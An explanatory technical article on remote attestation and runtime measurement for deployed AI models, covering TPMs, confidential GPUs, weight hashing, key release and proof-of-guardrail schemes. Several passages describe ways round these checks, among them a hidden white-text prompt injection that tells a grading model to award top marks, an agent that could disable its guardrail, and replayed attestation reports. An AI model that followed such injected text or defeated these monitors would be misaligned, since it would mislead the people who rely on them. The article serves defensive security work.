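# Remote Attestation and Runtime Measurement for Monitoring Deployed AI Models

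## What is remote attestation, and what does it add to monitoring a model?

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a computer sends signed evidence of its hardware and software state to a party that cannot inspect it directly. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives examples of its use. A company can refuse network access to a laptop with altered software, and a manufacturer can withhold a machine-learning model until the device that will run it has provided this evidence.

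A deployed model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and an inference server, the software and hardware that load those weights and use them to answer requests. Both usually sit in a data centre that the model's users never see. A hospital that sends patient notes to the model cannot inspect the machine, and neither can an auditor who wants to know whether the version now answering questions is the one that passed last month's tests. They can ask the operator, but Mike Bursell, who directs an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, explains in the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* why that does not help. Customers ask for a protected environment because they do not trust the host, he says, so they cannot rely on the host's assurance that the environment exists.

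A machine's report on its own state is unreliable if ordinary software produces it. Malware that runs with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch that program off, and Osborn and Challener conclude in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (2013) that software cannot effectively verify itself. An attacker who controls the operating system can make it send the same report that a healthy one would. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues therefore regard reliable attestation without hardware support as hopeless in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (2026).

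### Measurements and the hardware that signs them

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single bit of a weights file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. In this field, a measurement is a hash of code, data or configuration that the machine records so that later changes can be detected. The holder of a private key then adds a digital signature to the measurement, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

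Hashes and signatures are not enough on their own, because an attacker who controls the machine could take a signing key from ordinary memory and sign any hash he liked. The key has to be held out of his reach by a component called a root of trust. Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification for the chips most often used for this purpose, defines a root of trust as a component that people must trust because they could not detect its misbehaviour. A buyer can find out how the component works and who has certified it, but cannot test from outside whether it is working correctly.

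The chip is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which has its own memory and processor, stores measurements in registers, and signs them. It does not inspect the software on the machine, so other code has to send it each measurement. Osborn and Challener say the design is modest because the industry consortium behind it wanted to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC.

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor itself shields a region of memory, often that of an entire virtual machine, from the host's operating system and administrators. When such a virtual machine starts on AMD's version, SEV-SNP, a security processor on the chip computes a digest of the configuration, the memory layout and the initial memory contents, and later signs it on request. The accounts by Thomas and colleagues and by Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without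 Exposing the Model*, limit this measurement to what is there at launch. Bursell describes it slightly too broadly, as a hash of every bit in the memory. The limit matters for a model because a server that loads its weights after launch needs a further step to measure them.

These mechanisms developed over some twenty-five years. Osborn and Challener trace the TPM to the late 1990s, when malware had begun to attack firmware and boot code that antivirus programs rarely examined. According to the book chapter *TPM Capabilities*, the original design already had commands to extend, read and sign a register. The much revised version 2.0 became an international standard with ISO/IEC's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2015). Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture continued measurement after boot. With it, the kernel hashes selected files when programs open or run them, and can add the results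 to the TPM's registers. Intel's SGX then put a protected region inside the processor, though only for part of a single program, and AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX extended the protection to whole virtual machines. This protection still didn't cover the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a model's arithmetic. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), new accelerators support encrypted connections that end inside the protected virtual machine, so the host's operating system no longer sits between processor and accelerator.

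### The extend operation

A TPM has only a few registers, while starting a server involves many pieces of software. The TPM therefore folds each new measurement into what the register already holds. No command writes a value into the register directly. Software can only ask the TPM to extend it:

new register = hash(old register followed by new measurement)

Take a machine that starts its firmware, then the operating system's kernel, then the inference server. Call their measurements F, K and S, and let the register begin at a known value, R0. The register passes through three states:

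R1 = hash(R0 followed by F)
R2 = hash(R1 followed by K)
R3 = hash(R2 followed by S)

R3 depends on all three components and on their order. To illustrate this, we can replace the real hash with a toy rule that multiplies the old register value by 7, adds the new measurement, and keeps the remainder after division by 101. The register starts at 0, and the measurements are 12 for the firmware, 30 for the kernel and 45 for the inference server.

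| What the machine loads | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware (12), kernel (30), server (45) | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| The same, with an altered kernel (31) | 12 | 14 | 42 |
| Kernel (30), firmware (12), server (45) | 30 | 20 | 84 |

A verifier that expects 35 will notice both the altered kernel and the changed order. But an attacker can defeat the toy rule. If the altered kernel leaves the register at 14, the attacker can work out that a server with measurement 38 would bring the total back to 35. A real hash function prevents this, because no known computing effort is enough to find an input that produces a chosen 32-byte result. The attacker also can't remove a measurement, because the extend calculation runs only one way, as Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers*.

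Attestation depends on the strength of the hash function, which can weaken as researchers find better attacks. The first TPMs used SHA-1, which was designed so that an attacker would need about 2^80 attempts to find two inputs with the same hash. Osborn and Challener report that an attack published in 2005 cut this to 2^69, and that by 2013 estimates were about 2^61.5. TPM 2.0 therefore lets manufacturers change the hash algorithm.

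Each component measures the next one before handing over control, so by the time a malicious kernel runs, its hash is already in the register. Nothing measures the first code, so it has to sit in write-protected memory. On the Linux machine that Thomas and colleagues built, the firmware measures a small loader, which measures the main boot loader, which measures the kernel and its initial file system. A script then measures the security policies. The team altered the configurable boot components one at a time and restarted the machine. Each time, the registers differed and the TPM did not release the machine's signing key. The team used a software emulator instead of a physical TPM and excluded attacks on the firmware, so the test supports the logic of the chain but provides little evidence of how well a real chip withstands an attacker with tools.

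Engineers call this process measured boot. It starts everything and keeps a record. Many PCs also have secure boot, in which the firmware checks the boot loader's signature and refuses to start the boot loader if the check fails.

Legitimate updates and attacks both change the final value, so a verifier that sees only that value cannot tell a routine kernel patch from a break-in. Thomas and colleagues call schemes that report only the final value fragile for this reason. Usually, the machine solves this by keeping a log of the individual measurements and sending it with the signed value. The verifier repeats the extend calculation over the log, confirms that the result matches the signed value, and can then see which component differs.

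### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a customer's software is about to send confidential documents to an inference server on a machine with a TPM.

1. The customer's side generates a nonce, a fresh random value, and sends it to the machine.
2. Software on the machine passes the nonce to the TPM and names the registers to report.
3. The TPM hashes the register values together with the nonce and signs the result. The signed result goes by the name of a quote.
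4. The machine returns the quote, the log of measurements and the certificates for the signing key.
5. The customer's side checks that the certificates lead back to a manufacturer it trusts, that the signature is valid, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurements match the reference values, meaning those that approved and unmodified components should produce.
6. The customer's software sends the documents or closes the connection.

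Bicakci lists essentially the same checks for a TEE, where the processor signs the launch measurement with a key that its manufacturer has certified.

Remote attestation depends on certificates for the TPM's keys. A TPM comes with an endorsement key, or can generate one from a secret seed, and the manufacturer certifies that the key belongs to a genuine device. If the TPM signed every quote with that key, different websites could recognise the machine and pool what they know about its user, so the TPM creates separate attestation keys. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for keys, confirms that an attestation key is held in a genuine TPM and issues a certificate for it. An attestation key signs only digests that the TPM has computed itself. The TPM also begins each of its own reports with a special marker and will not let an attestation key sign outside data that begins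 with the same marker. Without that rule, malware could write a false quote and have the TPM sign it as ordinary data.

Even a genuine quote can come from the wrong computer. A compromised machine might forward the customer's nonce to an uncompromised one and return that machine's quote as its own. An attested channel, which is an encrypted connection whose key is bound to the evidence, protects against this. In SEV-SNP, the virtual machine puts its public key, or a fingerprint of the key, in a field of the report before the processor signs it, and the customer then encrypts only to that key.

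What the nonce proves is narrower than people tend to assume. It shows that the TPM signed after the customer asked, and nothing about when the machine took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues suggest adding two intervals and accepting the evidence only if

(time since the verifier sent the nonce) + (age of the measurement when the machine produced the evidence) < threshold.

Suppose a server started 40 days ago and answers within two seconds. It passes the nonce check but fails a one-hour freshness threshold, because its measurement is 40 days old. The machine itself reports that age, so the verifier must already have grounds to believe it. The gap between measurement and response is a serious problem for a model server that runs for weeks between restarts. Repeated measurement during operation can narrow the gap but cannot close it, because the machine's state can change the moment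 after it signs.

### The roles in RFC 9334

Engineers had built many such exchanges before they shared a vocabulary for them. RFC Editor's *RFC 9334 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023) announced one that January. RFC 9334 names the parts of an exchange and describes how they fit together, but it doesn't prescribe a protocol. Its official status is "Informational", although people often call it an internet standard.

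The attester is the machine that produces evidence. The verifier judges the evidence and issues an attestation result, and the relying party acts on that result. In the exchange above, the customer's software was both verifier and relying party, which the RFC allows. An endorser, typically the chip manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. The verifier owner and the relying party owner set the rules for accepting evidence and results, respectively.

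The company that runs the server for a hosted model may also publish the reference values and operate the verifier. The customer then learns from a successful check that the machine runs what the company says it should run. This is useful against an intruder or a careless data-centre operator, but much less so against the company itself. Trusted Computing Group similarly writes that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it refers to something real, such as an audit of the code.

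The RFC describes two patterns for the messages. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to any relying party that asks. An inference server could show thousands of customers the same result until it expires. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to a verifier and waits for the result. A customer can then choose a verifier it trusts and ask for fresh evidence. However, this model adds an exchange at the moment of use, and more parties handle the evidence, which may contain sensitive details about the machine's software.

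### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Monitoring a deployed model involves checking whether the approved software is loaded, whether it is computing correctly, and whether its behaviour is normal, and each check requires different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | A problem that this evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the approved software loaded? | Signed measurements that match reference values | A flaw in the approved software itself |
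| Is it computing correctly? | Repeated calculations, arithmetic checks, tests of the hardware | A correct calculation with the wrong model |
| Is its behaviour normal? | Telemetry and inspection of requests and answers, against a baseline | Harm that resembles ordinary use |

Attestation verifies which software was loaded, but not whether the processor computes correctly. A processor with a manufacturing defect may occasionally multiply two numbers wrongly without raising an error, a fault known as silent data corruption. The weights file would still be intact, its hash would match, and the attestation quote would be genuine, but some of the model's answers would be wrong. Finding the fault would require a check on the calculation itself.

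A machine can behave abnormally even when nothing on it is broken. Bicakci considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. An applicant could use white text on a white page to hide an instruction telling the model to award the maximum score. If the model follows it, every attestation check still passes, because the approved weights ran on approved software in a genuine TEE. Bicakci therefore adds a separate screening step before the model, and claims only that attestation shows which model and scoring rules processed which input, and that nobody altered the output afterwards. Audits and human reviewers assess whether the score was fair. Thomas and colleagues similarly note that, for conventional attacks, Linux inside a TEE is just as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux anywhere else.

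The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, treats two claims as one when it writes that customers now expect continuous proof that machines are "genuine and behaving correctly". A signed measurement can support the claim that a machine is genuine, but showing that it behaves correctly requires other evidence.

Attestation adds a reason to trust the monitoring data. Telemetry, the stream of measurements and events that a running system reports about itself, comes from software on the machine being monitored, and an intruder who controls that software can make the data look normal. If the intruder cannot reach the signing key and attestation shows that the approved reporting software is in place, the telemetry is more credible. RFC 9334 allows telemetry to be part of the signed evidence. The signature then establishes where the data came from, but someone still has to decide whether it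 indicates a problem.

Attestation "discloses rather than defeats" an attack, in the words of Thomas and colleagues. They describe a game that the attacker wins if the verifier approves a corrupt machine. A verifier that rejected every machine would never lose but would be useless, so a good verifier must pass healthy machines as well as reject corrupt ones. Someone also has to act on a failure, because attestation results that sit in a log nobody reads have no effect on security, as the Trusted Computing Group observes.

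The most direct way to act on an attestation result is to withhold something the machine needs until it passes. With Microsoft's BitLocker, the TPM releases the disk's decryption key only if its registers hold the expected values, so an altered boot loader leaves the disk unreadable. The machine-learning example in RFC 9334 does the same remotely. The manufacturer delivers the model in encrypted form and sends the key only after the device passes attestation. This keeps usable weights from a device that was altered before the check, but if an attacker compromises the device afterward, the key is already in its memory and a later failed check cannot remove it.

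## What can a provider prove about a model when it starts?

Much of what determines a language model's answers is loaded into memory after the processor takes its launch measurement, or is never in that memory. The weights matter most, but two servers with identical weights can still answer differently if they use different tokenizers, which cut text into numbered pieces for the model, or different system prompts, the standing instructions a provider places ahead of every request. The inference code determines how the server runs the weights and picks each word. The GPU that does the arithmetic has its own firmware and driver. A guardrail, meaning a filter or policy file around the model, can block or replace an answer the model has already produced.

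A provider can measure all of these, but the methods differ and so do the gaps they leave.

| What shapes the answer | How a provider can measure it | What can escape measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the files, or an integrity check during decryption | Changes in memory after loading |
| Tokenizer | A hash, in the same signed list as the weights | A tokenizer file that the list omits |
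| Inference code | The launch measurement of the virtual machine | Code that the server downloads later |
| GPU firmware and driver | The GPU's own signed report | The model and program that use the GPU |
| System prompt | A hash of the text or its template | Text that the server adds to each request |
| Guardrail settings | A launch measurement that includes code and settings | A filtering model on somebody else's server |

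The tokenizer, system prompt and guardrail settings are small files that a computer can hash in well under a second. If a provider keeps its system prompt secret, though, a customer who receives the hash has nothing to compare it with. The hash would still show that today's prompt is the same as yesterday's, or the same as the one an auditor read in confidence. But if the server adds the date or the user's name to the prompt, the hash changes whenever they do, so the provider has to measure the template and the code that fills it in instead.

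A hash identifies inference code without revealing what the code does. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends that everyone with data at stake be able to audit the source code. They also need reason to believe that the running program was built from that source. A reproducible build gives them that, because anyone who compiles the published code gets the same file, bit for bit, and can compute the expected measurement themselves. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the program into the final image. Otherwise someone has to compare the binary with the source using analysis tools, or trust whoever built it.

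Industry has not gone that far. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open system for serving models inside TEEs and compares it with earlier designs from Apple, Google and Anthropic. Apple publishes its software images in a public log but releases only part of its code and build process. Google and Anthropic had published neither binaries nor source code. The comparison relies on public documents, and the developers gave their own system full marks in all seven categories.

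### Evidence from the GPU

NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU has a root of trust on the chip. When the GPU boots in confidential mode, it measures its firmware in stages, much as a server does in a measured boot. It then opens an encrypted session with the driver inside the protected virtual machine. On request, it returns a signed set of measurements.

The CPU blocks the GPU from reading the virtual machine's protected memory directly. As NVIDIA explains, the driver therefore passes data through a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. The driver encrypts prompts or weights before placing them there, and the GPU copies them out and decrypts them. A host administrator who reads the buffer sees only ciphertext, but can still observe the timing of transfers and some information about the commands.

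The verifier compares the GPU's measurements with reference values for its firmware and driver, and checks that confidential mode is on. This does not show which model ran, because an H100 returns the same measurements whether it runs the original model, a tampered copy, or a program that is not a language model. Evidence about the model has to come from the CPU side, where software in the protected virtual machine loads the weights and starts the inference server.

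The CPU's evidence is also incomplete without the GPU's. An approved virtual machine might be connected to a GPU with confidential mode switched off, which would leave the prompts and weights unprotected in the GPU's memory. A verifier needs both reports, a combination known as composite attestation, and must confirm that they belong together. If it accepted them separately, a dishonest operator could turn off confidential mode and submit a fresh CPU report with a GPU report saved the month before, and both signatures would be valid.

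The verifier can detect this trick by issuing one random value, called a nonce, and requiring it in both signed reports. The saved GPU report then fails because it doesn't contain the new nonce. The operator could still forward the nonce to a healthy GPU in another rack. To rule that out, the verifier relies on the measured software in the virtual machine to request the GPU's report over its own encrypted session and accept no substitute.

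Outsiders have trouble checking how well NVIDIA's part works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct the system's design themselves in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. They note that customers can switch it on without changing their applications, which makes it easy to adopt without understanding what it protects. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* set minimum versions for the GPU's firmware, the operating systems and the verification tools, and every firmware or driver update requires new reference values.

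For accelerators without such a mode, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a weaker arrangement in which the hardware lets only the CPU's TEE reach the accelerator. They call it "not airtight" because data travel between the two chips unencrypted. Their guide also doesn't cover the security of the links between accelerators. This is a considerable omission because the largest models run on many GPUs at once, and a provider would have to protect the traffic among them and collect a report from each.

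### Hashing more than 100 gigabytes

An ordinary hash such as SHA-256 processes a file one block at a time, and each step needs the previous result, so adding processor cores does not speed up the hashing of a single file. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an older language model of 8.6 gigabytes, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, 100 gigabytes would take about five minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) likewise estimates several minutes for 100 gigabytes, and tens of minutes for a model approaching a terabyte. A provider adding servers to meet a surge in demand would be tempted to skip the check or reuse an old result.

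Hashing on the CPU also leaves a gap between checking the weights and using them. The CPU hashes the weights, checks the hash, and copies the weights to the GPU. Someone with access to the GPU's memory or to the connection between the CPU and GPU could alter the weights after the check, and the recorded hash would not reflect the change.

If the provider stores the weights encrypted, the server has to read and decrypt every byte, and authenticated encryption uses the same pass to check that nobody has altered them. The provider encrypts the weights with a secret key and stores a short tag with the result. The server recomputes the tag during decryption and rejects the data if the tags differ. AES-GCM, a common method, can process at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so the provider has to divide a larger file into numbered pieces, and the loader has to confirm that all are present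 and in order. The check adds little work to decryption, but it is of limited use to customers because anyone with the key can encrypt a different model that also passes, and a customer without the key cannot run the check.

A publisher can sign a manifest, which lists a model's files or layers with a hash for each, to give customers a public record to check the model against. Gan and Ghodsi use the format of Sigstore, a software-signing system that ties each signature to the signer's identity. The signed record takes up 558 bytes with a single hash for the whole model, and about 294 kilobytes with a hash for each of the 932 layers of ResNet152, an image-recognition model. Hashing each layer lets an auditor see which layers have changed after further training.

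A manifest gives the expected hash and identifies who vouches for it, but the server still has to hash the weights and compare the result. Each manifest also covers only one version of the model. Spoczynski and Melara point out that current schemes require the whole model to be signed again after any change to its parameters, and that one signer cannot account for the separate contributions of the data supplier, the original developer and the company that adapted the model.

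The delay itself can be reduced by hashing on the GPU, which has thousands of computing units and much faster memory. This requires a hash that does not proceed strictly in sequence, and a Merkle tree provides one. The GPU cuts the weights into blocks, hashes the blocks simultaneously, and then combines the results in pairs until one value remains. For four blocks with hashes H1 to H4, the calculation is:

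H12 = hash(H1 followed by H2)
H34 = hash(H3 followed by H4)
root = hash(H12 followed by H34)

Changing any block changes the root hash. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, the default in Gan and Ghodsi's program, a 100-gigabyte model has about 12.2 million blocks and needs 24 rounds of pairing. After updating one block, the provider recomputes that block's hash and the 24 above it, and can reuse the rest. The root hash differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the publisher has to supply one computed with the same block size and order as the provider uses.

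Gan and Ghodsi found that SHA-256 in a Merkle tree ran 1.1 to 30 times as fast on a workstation GPU, the RTX A6000, as on the CPU, depending on the model and the version of their program. On the A100, a data-centre GPU, the best result was 52.4 times. Their headline figure of 269 times is for SHA-3, another hash function. SHA-256 gains less because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. One version of their program needed a second copy of the model in GPU memory, which would be impractical for a model that nearly fills its GPUs. Another needed only 54 extra megabytes for GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, with 1.6 billion parameters. The results are encouraging for models of 100 gigabytes, but Gan and Ghodsi did not test any that large.

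Another method, lattice hashing, adds the blocks' hashes together instead of arranging them in a tree. When a block changes, a program can update the total by subtracting the old hash and adding the new one. Because addition ignores order, each block's position has to be included in its hash. Otherwise, an attacker could rearrange the weights without changing the total. In tests, lattice hashing ran 5 to 500 times as fast on the GPU as on the CPU.

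Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs designed a similar system for Intel's GPUs and claim that it cuts signing time "from minutes to seconds". They publish no timings to support this, and the "Performance Results" section of their paper is empty. They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That could only apply to weights already in the GPU's memory, because the connection from the CPU takes about 31 milliseconds to deliver one gigabyte at the 32 gigabytes per second they cite.

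Their sample code also has a gap of the kind they set out to close, because it reads the file once to hash it and again to load the model. An attacker who swaps the file between the two reads evades the check. They list hardware attestation of the result as a future capability. Until then, a verifier has to trust the program that reports the hash. Gan and Ghodsi similarly assume that the user's verification software is sound.

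A provider can combine these methods by using a manifest for the reference value, the GPU for a fast hash, and encryption for secrecy. But a customer has no evidence of this unless the loader, the program that brings the weights into memory, adds its result to the signed evidence, which it can do by extending a register with the weights' hash. The customer can then identify the loader from the launch measurement and the weights from the register entry. Without that entry, the customer can establish that an approved loader ran, but not which weights it loaded.

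### Releasing the key to the weights

Withholding the key to encrypted weights until attestation succeeds, as in RFC 9334's example, can also keep the weights from the company that hosts them. A key management service holds the key. In the procedure that Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out, the loader inside the TEE generates a temporary key pair and sends the service an attestation document containing the public key. The service checks the signature and the measurement, and refuses to release the weights' key if somebody has altered the loader. If both checks pass, it encrypts the key so that only the loader can decrypt it, and sends it back. The host carries these messages but cannot read the key.

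Usually, one key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which never leaves the service, encrypts the first. The loader sends the encrypted first key to the service along with its attestation document, and the service returns the key in a form the loader can open. The provider can therefore keep the encrypted weights and the encrypted key in ordinary cloud storage.

Security depends heavily on who controls the service that releases the key. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, since it may already support attestation. But an intruder who takes over the provider's administrator account there can change the release policy and authorise himself, without touching the loader. The provider avoids that risk by running the service on its own machine, but then has to write software to validate attestation documents, which is easy to get wrong. It can also run the service inside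 the TEE, so that the key originates there and never leaves. A report by the research institute RAND, cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in effect requires this for models whose theft would be most dangerous. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so they hold the key only in memory and lose it when the machine stops.

The guide also recommends logging each decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. An unexpected request for the key would then stand out in the log, or fail if the service was offline.

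Key release protects the provider more than the customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise writing one generic loader that can serve many models, so that its code rarely changes and auditors have less to examine. The launch measurement is then the same whether the loader later receives the key for an expensive model or a cheap one. The provider knows which key its key service released, but the customer doesn't unless the evidence includes the weights' hash.

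### One request from start to finish

The *OpenPcc* prototype combines CPU evidence, GPU evidence and an attested channel on hardware that anyone can buy. It runs Llama-3 8B, an openly available language model, on one H100 GPU attached to a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. A second machine, the gateway, forwards requests to this virtual machine, called the inference node, but never holds the keys to read them.

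When the node starts, it generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the protected virtual machine. A user's software, the client, then asks the gateway for evidence. If the gateway has no recent result, the node collects a signed report from the CPU and another from the GPU and sends both to Intel Trust Authority, a service that acts as verifier. The node also submits its public key, which enters the signed evidence as

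report data = SHA-512(verifier's nonce followed by the node's public key)

Intel's service returns one signed token covering both processors, and the gateway forwards it to the client with the node's public key.

The client checks that Intel signed the token. It then checks the token's claims, including whether debugging is off on both processors, whether the GPU is the expected model with secure boot enabled, and whether the GPU's measurements match their reference values. Finally, it recomputes the SHA-512 hash from the nonce and the public key it received. If the gateway had substituted its own key, the result would not match, and the client would stop before sending anything.

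Once the checks pass, the client derives a shared secret from its own private key and the node's public key. The node can derive the same secret from its own private key and the client's public key. The client encrypts the prompt and sends it through the gateway, which sees only the ciphertext and the node's address. The node decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer. Before sending the answer, it erases the prompt and the model's intermediate results, because researchers have reconstructed prompts from such results. An outside relay can also hide the user's network address from the node.

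This arrangement gives the customer a better reason for trust than the operator's word, because Intel and NVIDIA vouch for the hardware and neither runs the inference service. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, by contrast, Apple makes the chips, certifies them and operates the service.

Some features of the prototype weaken the evidence. Intel's service supplies the nonce rather than the client, and the gateway can reuse a token until it expires, so the client may be relying on a check that is five minutes old. The client also accepts a processor whose security status is "OutOfDate", which means it may lack fixes for known flaws. On the CPU side, the design calls for checking the system's software against published measurements, but the description of the finished client mentions only the digest of the virtual machine's firmware. Intel TDX records software loaded after the firmware in separate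 registers, so a modified inference server could pass if the client ignored them.

The developers also list no check that identifies the model's weights, so a customer can verify where the prompt will be processed but not that Llama-3 8B will answer it. Adding the weights' hash to the signed evidence, and a reference value for it to the client's policy, would let the customer verify the model too.

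### What the protection costs

*OpenPcc* compares the protected system with the same gateway and serving software running with TDX and the GPU's confidential mode off. The developers tested 16 combinations, with prompts of 32 to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) and up to 64 requests at a time, and took the median of 50 measured requests for each. With protection on, the median delay before the first token rose by 6.73 percent across the combinations, and the speed of later tokens fell by a median of 3.78 percent.

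The overhead was highest when the GPU had the least work. For a single request with a 32-token prompt, the first token took 28.9 percent longer to arrive. In the heaviest test, the wait rose from 2,700 to 2,722 milliseconds, less than one percent. Most users of a chat service would not notice either difference.

Attestation itself is slow, at about two seconds for each new token from Intel's service, but many requests can share the result. If N requests use one token, the average cost of each is

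2,032 ms / N + 1.53 ms

where the second term is the time that the client's own checks take. The prototype produced 88 tokens a second for a single user, so it could complete about 41 answers of 128 tokens in a minute. If the gateway fetched new evidence every minute, attestation would add about 51 milliseconds per request. At five minutes it would add about 11. A provider that wants fresher evidence therefore pays for it in delay, although a busy server spreads the cost over more requests.

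These percentages are measured against a baseline that already includes the slowdown from the gateway. With 64 simultaneous requests and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the gateway alone cut the speed of each answer from 63 tokens a second to 26. The developers exclude that loss because a commercial service would need a gateway anyway. They also switched on TDX, the GPU's confidential mode and their own encryption together, so the result is roughly an upper limit on the slowdown from the GPU mode in this setup. Because Llama-3 8B fits on one GPU, the test does not include the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which would affect a much larger model.

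### Proof that a guardrail ran

Providers often assure users that a filter, or guardrail, screens what their model does. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can prove part of that claim without disclosing the rest of the system. In the paper's scenario, a developer uses a messaging service to offer strangers an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as web search. The developer wants to keep the system prompt and other instructions private, while users want to know that the advertised guardrail was not skipped.

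The developer puts the guardrail inside a public program that controls everything entering and leaving the agent. This program runs in a TEE, which measures it at launch. Only then does the program load the private agent. When a user sends a request x and receives an answer r, the TEE signs a document that contains the program's measurement and the value

d = hash(x followed by r)

The user compares the measurement with that of the published code and recomputes d from their own copy of the exchange. If both match and the signature is valid, the published program handled the request and produced the answer, so the guardrail ran. The user can check the proof offline in about 5 milliseconds, without seeing the agent.

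Jin and colleagues tested the scheme with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer in another 100. Verification detected the change every time. These tests check that the implementation works as designed, but not Amazon's protection of the TEE, which the scheme assumes is sound.

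The protected versions of the guardrails and the agent took 25 to 38 percent longer than the unprotected ones, and each signed document added about 98 milliseconds. The percentages are approximate because response times varied widely between requests. The server also cost 18.5 times as much, at 19.2 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent, because the TEE has to hold an entire small operating system in memory. A month of continuous use would still cost only about 140 dollars, compared with 8 dollars without the TEE.

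An answer can have a valid proof and still be harmful, because the guardrail may be wrong. In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, detected only 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and 41 percent of the messages it flagged were safe. A fact-checking guardrail did better but still missed 19 percent of the false claims.

Users must be able to examine the guardrail's code, so a dishonest developer can also study it and privately test wordings until false financial advice gets past the filter. He can then publish that advice with a genuine proof attached. The agent itself is another risk because it enters the TEE after the measurement. If it can run commands there, it might disable or bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only text instructions, which cannot execute by themselves.

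The measurement in these experiments did not cover even the guardrail's own model. The program sent messages to Llama Guard 3 through an outside service, and sent the agent's requests to GPT-5.1 the same way. The measured code shows which address it contacted and what it did with the reply. Secure connections can confirm that the address was genuine, but users must trust the outside company about which weights produced the verdict.

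## How can the system be checked again while it runs?

A check at boot cannot detect problems that arise later. According to Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a machine can pass that check and then load unauthorised code, pick up malware in its kernel or start sending data to an attacker.

A model server is particularly exposed because it accepts text from strangers and operators often build it in Python, which lets a program fetch or generate more code after it has started. Operators also have a reason to leave the server running, since restarting it means reloading the weights.

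Security engineers call the general problem "time of check to time of use". A program checks something and uses it later, and the check misses any change made in between. The gap may be short, as when Spoczynski and Melara's sample code hashes a weights file and then reads it again to load it. If a server is checked only at boot, the gap lasts as long as the server runs. An engineer can move the check to the moment of use, prevent changes in between, or repeat the check often enough to keep the gap short. Linux has tools for all three approaches, but none is complete on its own.

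### Checking files as programs open them

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) moves the check to the moment of use by hashing files as programs open or run them. A policy selects which files to hash, such as everything a particular user owns. IMA can refuse access if the hash differs from a required value, which is how Thomas and colleagues used it. It can also allow access, log the file's path and hash, and extend a TPM register with the log entry.

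An intruder cannot remove an entry from this log without detection. If he runs an unapproved program for two seconds and then deletes the file, the program's hash stays in the log, provided the policy covers that program. If he also deletes the log entry, the log no longer matches the register, which only a restart can clear.

Keylime, an open-source system, collects these logs from many machines. A central verifier regularly requests a fresh quote and the current IMA log from an agent on each machine, checks the log against the quote, and looks up every log entry in a list of approved hashes. *TPM-Based Continuous Remote Attestation and Integrity Verification for 5G VNFs on Kubernetes* (Emran, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) gives the default polling interval as about two seconds.

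One team tried Keylime on a small cluster that ran parts of a 5G phone network in containers, which package a program with its files but share the host's kernel. IMA keeps one log for the whole machine, so the team added a field showing which group of containers produced each entry. This let the verifier mark one group as untrusted without rejecting the whole machine. It did so when the team ran the ordinary utilities cat and curl by hand inside one group, because neither was on its list of allowed programs. The verifier also reported pause and busybox, helper programs that the cluster's management software starts routinely.

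Average processor use rose by at most 0.04 percentage points, but the test was very limited. The team checked only one directory of programs, to keep the log manageable. They argue that the system would expose a container escape or a malicious library, but they did not run those attacks.

Emran and colleagues also cite an empirical study by Ruffin and colleagues, who found that Keylime could detect ransomware, rootkits and file tampering. However, it missed files in locations the policy did not measure, and it raised false alarms after system updates.

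IMA is better at measuring compiled programs than the interpreted code common in AI systems. When someone starts a Python program, the kernel runs the Python interpreter, which IMA can hash. The interpreter then reads the script as a file, and IMA hashes the script only if the policy covers such reads. Some code may never exist as a file, including code that the interpreter receives over the network or generates in memory, and machine code that a just-in-time compiler produces while a program runs. Spina and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend monitoring the behaviour of interpreted programs as well.

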